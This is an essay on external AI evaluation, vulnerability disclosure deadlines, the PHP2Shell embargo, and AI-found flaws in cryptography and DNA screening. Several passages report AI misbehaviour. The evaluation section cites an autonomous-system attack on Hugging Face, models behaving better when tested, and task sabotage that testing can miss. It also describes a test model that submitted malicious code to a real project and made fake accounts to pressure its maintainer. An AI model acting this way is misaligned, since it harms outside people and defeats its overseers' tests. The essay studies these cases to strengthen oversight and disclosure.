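METR's first big report from inside Anthropic shows how much a redaction can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

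METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Its estimate from one index of model performance was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

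With a range that wide, readers need the evidence to judge which figure to believe. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

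The UK Parliament's business committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title that day, recognising the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but asking Anthropic to show the committee a confidential copy by 11 December.

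Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the material, but that reason is much weaker when applied to letting people who don't build AI read it in confidence. Until somebody else sees the evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement, and having to trust one small team is a lesser version of the problem that evaluators exist to solve.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

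An evaluator that sees only the finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the hosting site Hugging Face. The attack arose long before outsiders normally test a model, so a final check could not have caught it. Apollo adds that some risks depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

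Tests can miss a rare fault even if the model behaves the same way in them as in deployment. Suppose it sabotages one task in 10,000. An evaluator with enough access to run 1,000 tasks has only a 9.5% chance of seeing this, while one that can run 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

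Poor access can cause false alarms too. In its review of the February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model was automating research. An evaluator without those tests might have wrongly reported a danger.

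Testing an unfiltered model can mislead as well. It measures what the model can produce without filters, but the public version may have several layers of them. If a headline reports the unfiltered result as though anybody could get it, the evaluator has scared people about a version they can't use. So it matters that SecureBio reports which version it tested.

### Money, friendships and mistakes

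METR runs on donations, but several of the companies it assesses have given it free access to their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed it more non-public information than in earlier projects and gave it more control over the text. METR still needed their approval to disclose non-public facts. It admitted that its need to stay on good terms with the companies had affected its process and some of its claims.

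Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has over it.

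Gyges is right that METR lacks the legal power of a bank supervisor, since it works at a developer's invitation. But the conclusion goes too far, because METR has already published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to phrase differently. Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff are hard to avoid in a field this small, where many of the people who understand how to test a leading model have worked at or near a developer. Disclosing these friendships helps readers but doesn't make them harmless.

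Larger firms have other conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic made the consultancy Accenture one of its evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and bad news about a leading model could hurt that business. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is a point in its favour, but a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

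Evaluators also make mistakes, which can hurt people outside the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

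### Audits, and the objection about security

Some researchers propose frontier AI auditing, which would go much further than a small pilot. Outside experts would check a developer's safety and security claims against its confidential records and publish a verdict that others could rely on, as financial auditors do with company accounts. They would examine the whole organisation, including who can access the model's weights, whether monitoring was switched on, and what happened to the last serious report.

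Developers accept part of the case for outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says that outside assessments can add expertise and confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", but insists that they be secure. This concern is sensible because someone who stole a leading model's weights could run it without safeguards, and each outsider with access is another person for thieves to target.

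METR's record gives some support to the worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. It also restricts the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who use code names for unreleased models.

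The security objection is mainly about where auditors work. Anthropic and OpenAI now have evaluators use company equipment on company premises, so the most sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building. If that is safe enough for METR and Transluce, it should be safe enough for an auditor with a wider remit. Security is also a poor reason to stop an evaluator from reporting an embarrassing result that contains no secrets.

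Some people who favour outside scrutiny raise a more serious objection. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check figures against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests that they may have trained their models to pass. Cotra would rather make the evidence public, so that many researchers can debate it, than rely on the private judgement of a few experts.

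Standards for independent evaluators are at an early stage. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has produced guidance for outside evaluators, which the UK's AISI describes as the network's first.

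Cotra's objection applies best to claims about what a model might do. Many claims about how a developer handled a report are much simpler to check. An auditor with access to the developer's records could establish when somebody read the report, whether the fix stopped the jailbreak, and whether anyone else had used it first. Those checks need logs and a few interviews, and a developer could allow them now.

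## Deadlines, leaks and developers who do not answer

A discoverer can send a sound report to the right address and still hear nothing for months. Discoverers usually guard against this by setting a deadline. They say at the start that some account of the finding will become public after a certain number of days, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline gives the recipient time to fix the problem. It also prevents the recipient from delaying publication indefinitely, as vendors could until 2000, when CERT/CC stopped waiting for fixes before it published.

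### How long finders wait

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the usual deadline. Under its 2021 rules, a vendor that released a patch within 90 days got about 30 more days before Google published the technical details, so that users had time to install the patch. In July 2025 the team began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw.

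AI developers now find flaws in other people's software in large numbers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn opposite conclusions about deadlines. Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports it sends on 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It argues that the old deadline assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Models can now help write the fix, and if one model can find a bug, it is increasingly likely that someone else will find it with another.

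OpenAI sets no deadline. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix properly. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish without consent if attacks have begun, if the vendor is unreachable or isn't acting diligently, or if OpenAI thinks publication is essential to the public interest.

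Anthropic has good evidence that flaws get rediscovered, since Google's AI found the old flaw in server firmware months before Anthropic's did. But OpenAI's worry about repair time also has support, including figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, the figure is little evidence that repairs are keeping up with discovery.

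A deadline works only if the recipient believes it will be enforced. Anthropic has let some serious reports run past its 90-day limit without publishing them, and has now given those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long. Maintainers who notice this may treat the new dates as negotiable too.

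The August 2026 policy of Transluce, an independent evaluator, covers flaws in AI systems themselves. Transluce counts something as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, would meaningfully help attackers in the near term, and has a feasible technical fix. The most severe jailbreaks, including universal ones, can qualify. Transluce normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

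Transluce treats most other problems, such as deception, manipulation and sycophancy, as behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to tell the developer about these before the public, based on whether a fix exists, whether the developer would probably make it in time, and whether secrecy would help anyone. News that a chatbot feeds its users' delusions, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, is of little use to attackers, and users could switch to a safer product the same day.

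The policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mostly help attackers, such as instructions for making a weapon. It may also withhold some attack prompts even from the developer, because a developer with the full set could block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. A developer that offers no safe harbour, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers, may get no advance notice. A binding agreement can override the whole policy, and Transluce works inside OpenAI under one.

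The weak point in Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability is that it requires a feasible fix. If a developer says it can't repair a universal jailbreak, the jailbreak arguably no longer counts as one, and the 60-day limit no longer applies.

| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Flaws in other people's software | Flaws in other people's software | Security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
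| Normal limit | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | None | 60 days |
| If attacks have begun | 7 days | May publish | No separate rule |
| If nobody answers | Aims to go to a coordinator after 15 days | May publish, or tell coordinators and CISA | No separate rule |
| Reasons for more time | Software that is hard to update, or a change to a technical standard | Open-ended already | Agreement with a developer that is trying to fix the flaw |

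Anthropic's 30 days apply only to other people's software. For faults that people report in its own systems, it still sets itself no deadline.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs

The best-known evidence comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure raised a vendor's likelihood of releasing a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

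Publishing a flaw can speed up the patch, but it can also increase attacks. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch while the flaw is secret, and a 2.5% chance once it is public. Publication then cuts the average wait from 100 days to 40. But if it also makes attacks more than 2.5 times as frequent, users will suffer more attacks in those 40 days than they would have in 100. Schneier thought that an automatic attack tool raised the danger by orders of magnitude. On those figures, publishing the full details of an unpatched flaw usually harms the product's users more than it helps them. Deadlines help users mostly by giving vendors a reason to finish the patch before publication.

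A recent example is weaker evidence. In November 2026 the firm Alt Security described flaws it had found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that all five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, while many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the firm may have chosen to publish those five flaws because the fixes were ready.

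### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, two critical PHP flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, made a long embargo hard to maintain. Either flaw could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

- 2024: Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, but nobody could exploit them and the maintainers left them unfixed, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, knew about one of the two PHP2Shell flaws that year but could not agree on a fix, as Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports.
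- August 2026: The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, found both independently. PHP's security team opened an advisory on 27 August.
- 25 September: A developer proposed a fix for the more serious flaw. The final version, dated 18 October, changed 390 files.
- 17 October: Amazon recorded an attempted attack, four days before any patch was available, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
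- 20 October: An anonymous post described the danger. Its author or the site took it down, but screenshots had already spread. The security company watchTowr then confirmed in public that the flaws were real.
- 21 October: PHP released the patches a day earlier than planned. Officials from the United States to Japan told companies to install them or consider going offline. Some Wikipedia services and the forum 4chan did go offline for a while, as Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports.
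- 28 October: Attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

The PHP flaws stayed secret for nearly eight weeks but leaked in the last two days. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process in some ways a model of cooperation between researchers and AI companies until it broke down at the end.

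Chainguard, which distributes hardened versions of open-source software, also released the fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified this. ericlbarnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports don't hold up. If attacks had begun, there was a good case for releasing the fixes early, but to everyone at once. When only one company's customers have them, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw while everyone else has no fix to install.

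Defenders also got poor advice from the leak. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about how serious the danger was but wrong about most of the details. The most commonly recommended settings change protected against only the less serious of the two flaws. Daubois did not find the official advisory's preferred stopgap in any of the unofficial write-ups. InfoQ reports that even after the release, operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had worked.

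Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts to exploit the flaws became widespread soon after the patches came out. But the mass hacking that many people feared had not happened by the end of the month. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known victims can't settle this, because either a false alarm or a successful emergency response would produce it. The breaches do show that the flaws could be exploited outside a laboratory.

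The earlier delay did more harm than the leak, which lost defenders about a day. The maintainers' judgement in 2024 was understandable, because Wiz described the eventual attack as needing "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". But AI can make such a chain much easier to find, so a maintainer who decides a bug is too hard to exploit should now set a date to review it.

### OpenAI's five stages

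On the day of the patches, OpenAI proposed a process for the next critical flaw in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. The maintainers, the researchers and a few technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also point leading AI models at the fix to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that protect many others get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, and a security firm might write a filter that blocks the attack.
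3. Governments hear about it. In the PHP case these included the White House's AI task force, CISA and several foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps operators to install the patch.

The maintainers make the final decision on who is told early. OpenAI suggests that they consider how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep the information secret. They would revisit the date if attacks began, the details leaked, a public patch revealed the flaw or work on the repair stalled.

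Telling people in stages reduces the risk of a leak, which grows with both the number of people who know and how long they must keep the secret. Suppose 50 organisations each have a 1 in 2,000 chance per day of leaking. If all of them learn of the flaw on the first day of a 55-day embargo, about as long as PHP's, the chance of a leak is about 75%. If they learn of it three days before the release, the chance is about 7%. But three days may be too short for a hospital or a bank to prepare. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance secrecy against preparation time and how long the whole embargo should last.

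It has also asked whether governments or operators should ever exploit a flaw to patch machines they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This would get patches to neglected servers, but a mistake could break thousands at once.

The plan suits a flaw in shared software better than a jailbreak. A developer that runs its own model can fix it for every user at once, so when a jailbreak works on several models, few people beyond the affected developers need to be told early. The plan also depends on maintainers answering, so it is little help to a discoverer who can't get a reply.

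### A fix that takes months to arrive

For some products, releasing a patch is only the first step in the repair. The 18-year-old flaw that Google's and Anthropic's models both found in EDK II, the code on which most server firmware is built, affects machines that load their operating system over a network. An attacker on that network can stop these machines from starting and, with detailed knowledge of their firmware, may also be able to run code before the operating system loads. In the laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to get past Secure Boot, a check meant to block unsigned software.

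EDK II's maintainers merged the corrected code on 15 October 2026, but it could protect a machine only after the manufacturer had built it into that model's firmware and the customer had installed the update. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) notes that one manufacturer, HPE, dates its corrected versions 11 to 13 November. ThreatRoundup reported that by early December most servers still lacked new firmware. The flaw had leaked by then and attack code was reportedly public, although nobody had reported a real attack.

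Anthropic's new rule allows 30 days between a patch and the full technical details, so it matters a great deal when the 30 days start. If they had started when the maintainers merged the code, they would have ended on 14 November, a day after the last of those HPE versions and long before many customers could install the fix. Starting them when most machines have the fix might delay publication for years, since some owners never update. Anthropic agrees a separate timetable with vendors whose software is hard to update. A discoverer can also allow for such cases by asking at the start who has to act after the patch exists and how long each of them needs.

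### Why AI makes embargoes harder to keep

In both the PHP case and the firmware case, separate teams using AI had found the same flaw before a fix reached users. Each additional team could leak the flaw, and teams that don't know about each other can't agree on a disclosure date unless a maintainer or coordinator puts them in touch.

A fix can also reveal the flaw. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so an attacker can read a fix as soon as it appears and ask a model what flaw it addresses. Maintainers used to have some time before the first working attack, because writing one took rare skill. Michael Leland, of the security company Island, told Sabin that the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" is "rapidly closing". Maintainers can prepare a fix privately and release it all at once, as PHP tried to do, but then fewer people can test it beforehand.

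The maintainers who have to make the repairs are overloaded, and many are volunteers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which launched a programme to help them, acknowledged that many already had to sort through more reports with the same limited time and resources. Shorter deadlines deal with the danger of rediscovery but add to this burden, so a finder who sets one should supply a tested patch if possible. Anthropic says it will do that, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

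Developers may also fail to answer because they are overloaded. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells recipients that they may feel overwhelmed, or unsure whether they can trust the report. Someone who hasn't answered for a week may be working through a long queue, or may have mistaken a genuine report for AI slop.

### When nobody answers

The steps below are for a serious flaw in an AI model whose developer doesn't reply. The suggested intervals are based on the 15 days after which Anthropic will turn to a coordinator and the 60 days after which Transluce normally publishes.

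| Day | Step | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report the flaw and propose a publication date | The developer can plan, and there is a dated record | A date can sound like a threat |
| 7 | Write to a second person or team at the developer | It solves the problem if the first message got lost, and nobody outside the company learns anything | It costs a week if the company is ignoring reports |
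| 15 | Ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to take the case | It may have a contact inside the company, and can warn other developers | It can't force a repair, and another organisation now holds the details |
| 30 | Approach an independent evaluator or a government body | An evaluator can confirm the danger, and a regulator may be able to demand an answer | Few evaluators take reports from strangers, and a jailbreak often breaks no law |
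| 60 | Publish a notice that leaves out the method | Silence no longer costs the developer nothing, and customers can protect themselves | It tells attackers that there is something to find, and nobody can take it back |

An automatic reply, like the one SpaceXAI sent to a report about a chemical weapon, shouldn't pause the deadline. A reply from a person who gives a repair date usually should, and the discoverer can then agree to wait longer. If the developer asks for more time without giving a date, the discoverer has reason to involve the coordinator, who can help negotiate one. Anyone who has signed an NDA should check with a lawyer before going beyond the second step.

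A second message takes little effort and sometimes works. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report to OpenAI, through the platform Bugcrowd, that ChatGPT had exposed other people's private data. The reviewers later reopened the case, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000. This is the reporter's own account, but it illustrates the difficulty, peculiar to AI, that a chatbot can invent a convincing medical record as easily as it can leak a real one. A second message should therefore add evidence that helps the reader tell the difference, such as the number of successful attempts or a comparison with another account that the discoverer owns. Resending the same text with a more alarming subject line is more likely to annoy people.

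The choice at day 30 depends on why the case is stuck. If the developer has replied but says the finding is harmless, an evaluator is more useful, because the dispute is about severity. If the developer may be breaking a law, for example by hiding a serious incident, the discoverer should go to the authority that enforces that law. If the danger concerns national security, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are better choices.

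Some findings need a faster timetable. If attackers are already using the flaw, the discoverer should write to the developer and the coordinator on the same day and aim for a public warning within a week. If a model gives real help with a biological or chemical weapon, the discoverer should tell the official bodies by day 7 and never include the method in a notice.

Before publishing a notice, the discoverer should show the draft to the coordinator or evaluator, who may notice a detail that gives too much away. The discoverer should also send the developer a copy a few days ahead, as a last chance to answer. The notice can name the model, list the dates of the unanswered messages, describe the possible harm in general terms and identify who holds the full report. It should leave out the prompts, the harmful answers and any hint about the method. If users can protect themselves, for example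 by turning off an agent's access to their email, that advice should come first.

Such a notice is less risky for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw, because attackers already assume that most models have jailbreaks and learn little from confirmation that one exists. With software, a rough hint can be enough for attackers to find the flaw, so it is better to name the product and a way to protect it, but not the faulty component until there is a patch.

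## Findings that no patch can fix

A disclosure deadline gives whoever can fix a flaw a reason to do so before the details come out. If no fix can be ready in time, publishing on the deadline gives attackers the method and leaves defenders as exposed as before. This can happen with a weakness in a common cipher, a new way to make a toxin, or a method of training much more capable AI models.

Encryption is slow to replace because it is built into so many systems. In June 2026, President Trump set a timetable for US government agencies, described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). On their most important systems, agencies must replace the methods for exchanging secret keys by 2030 and the methods for digital signatures by 2031. They have until 2035 to finish everything else. If somebody had found a way to break the old encryption in June 2026 and set a 90-day deadline for publishing it,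 the method would have become public more than three years before the first of these dates.

New encryption also can't protect messages that attackers have already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Suppose a hospital must keep each record confidential for *x* years and needs *y* years to replace its encryption. The last records it encrypts the old way must stay secret until *x* + *y* years from now, and an attack before then exposes some of them. If *x* is 10 and *y* is 4, the hospital should already worry about an attack 13 years away.

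But total silence is risky over such a long period. If attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of making the same discovery, they have about a 9% chance of making it within 90 days and a 77% chance within four years. Defenders therefore need a general warning long before anyone publishes the method. It makes more sense to tie publication of the method to conditions than to a date. The discoverer and the people who hold the secret could agree to publish once most of the important systems have changed over, or once somebody else publishes, and to review the decision every few months.

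### The lattice results: outside review, then publication

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer.

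The US standards agency NIST has based several of its post-quantum standards on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one lattice problem, learning with errors, the attacker must find a set of secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. School algebra would recover the numbers if the equations were exact, but each step of the algebra makes the errors larger until they hide the answer.

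Storing so many equations takes a lot of space. Two of the standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, save space with structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates the rest by a repeating pattern. The pattern also gives attackers something to exploit. Unstructured lattices lack it, so they are less efficient but may be open to fewer attacks.

An internal Anthropic model found an attack that exploits the structure. Anthropic sent this and other results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026, and also showed the results to the US government. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the same day the cryptographers, writing as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

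The attack needs a quantum computer, and its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. In simplified form, with *n* as the size of each structured part of the lattice, the difference looks like this:

| Size *n* | Exponential: 2^*n* steps | Quasi-polynomial: *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
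| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |

The last column makes the attack look far more practical than it is, because it leaves out a multiplier in the exponent. If the multiplier were 20, the entry for 256 would be 2^1,280. CIRG, which used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need, found that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A machine that had performed a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have done about 2^118.

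The best earlier attacks need much less computation than this one, but still far more than anyone can perform. The slower growth also matters less for the standards than the table suggests. It helps an attacker as *n* increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding more parts of that size.

Some of the other results helped defenders. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thought that part of the work strengthened the theory behind them. Anthropic also found no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers.

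CIRG still expected somebody to improve the new attack soon, and couldn't say whether the improvements would threaten systems in use. It advised organisations to:

- continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs;
- choose the highest security level that each application can support;
- combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery doesn't break both;
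- design systems so that they can replace a broken scheme quickly.

It also urged standards bodies to approve more kinds of public-key cryptography, even if some are less efficient. It asked AI developers to share not only their successes but also what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack. A strong model's failure to break a cipher is useful evidence that the cipher is sound, but a company has little reason to publish that result unless someone asks.

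NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic had said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. According to Matishak and Martin, the announcement still caused a backlash, and experts pointed out that useful quantum computers are years away.

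The review took two weeks and gave readers an estimate of the danger made by people outside the company announcing the discovery. Publication was reasonable because no attacker could use the method yet, and designers could start preparing alternatives. The drawback is that hostile researchers can also build on the papers.

### The DNA study: repair in confidence, then restricted release

In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could disguise a toxin from the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* almost two years later, reported that the tools could. The team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on computers,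 and thousands got past the screening, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

Horvitz and Wittmann began the work as a case study for a workshop in October 2023. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council brought the paper to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

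The researchers then had to fix the problem without making it public. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two DNA companies. They also consulted Microsoft's security staff, who helped them adopt a procedure like CERT's. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked whom they could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

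That rule is a sensible way to judge how much a person would gain from the details, but it is incomplete. Someone might be able to repeat an experiment in an afternoon but never have thought of trying it, in which case the idea is the dangerous part. The rule also doesn't account for whether the person is trustworthy.

The confidential repair took ten months, and the team published only after companies had widely adopted the updated software. The updates still missed a small fraction of the potentially hazardous sequences. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. A later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not yet be able to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

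The repair may not last. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four updated screening programs. Two did well without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. But the researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools get better, and the alternatives under development are not ready for use. Unlike a software patch, which removes a particular fault, these updates have to keep pace with design tools that other people are improving for good reasons.

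#### How tiered access works

Publishing was difficult even after the repair, because the data and code could help somebody look for the remaining gaps. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could check and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. Horvitz was trying to stop the wrong people from reproducing the study, so he wasn't surprised when Science rejected the first version of the paper as too vague to reproduce.

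Their solution was to publish the paper but put the sensitive material behind an application process. It is run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out the arrangement:

1. The team sorted its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
2. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
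3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
4. The researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
5. IBBIS can release material more widely when the danger falls. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this permanently, and believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system before. Wittmann and colleagues used IBBIS again for the data from their 2026 study.

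The secrecy terms are better than those of the biological bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run. Anyone can read that the weakness existed and that companies repaired it, and the agreement has a way to lift restrictions later. But an IBBIS employee co-wrote the study, so a critic who wants to check it in full must apply to an organisation that took part in it, though a committee of experts makes the decision.

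NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends a similar approach for the design tools themselves, setting access according to each tool's risk and balancing security against fair access for scientists. But restrictions can slow urgent research, a concern that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises about a related proposal for biological data. In an outbreak, a committee that takes a month to approve a request could do more harm than the information it guards, so a tiered system needs an emergency procedure.

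### The undisclosed weaknesses: a warning without the details

On 2 December 2026, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement on the NSA website that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies didn't name the cryptography, and they did not think the discoveries posed "an immediate and widespread threat".

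The NSA also told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies supported the call. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) added in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

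The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

#### Reported limits on research

On 6 December, Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions (reprinted in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). According to the sources, the proposed rules would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses.

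The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. Presumably, either Anthropic had finished the lattice research by October or the pause had exceptions. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

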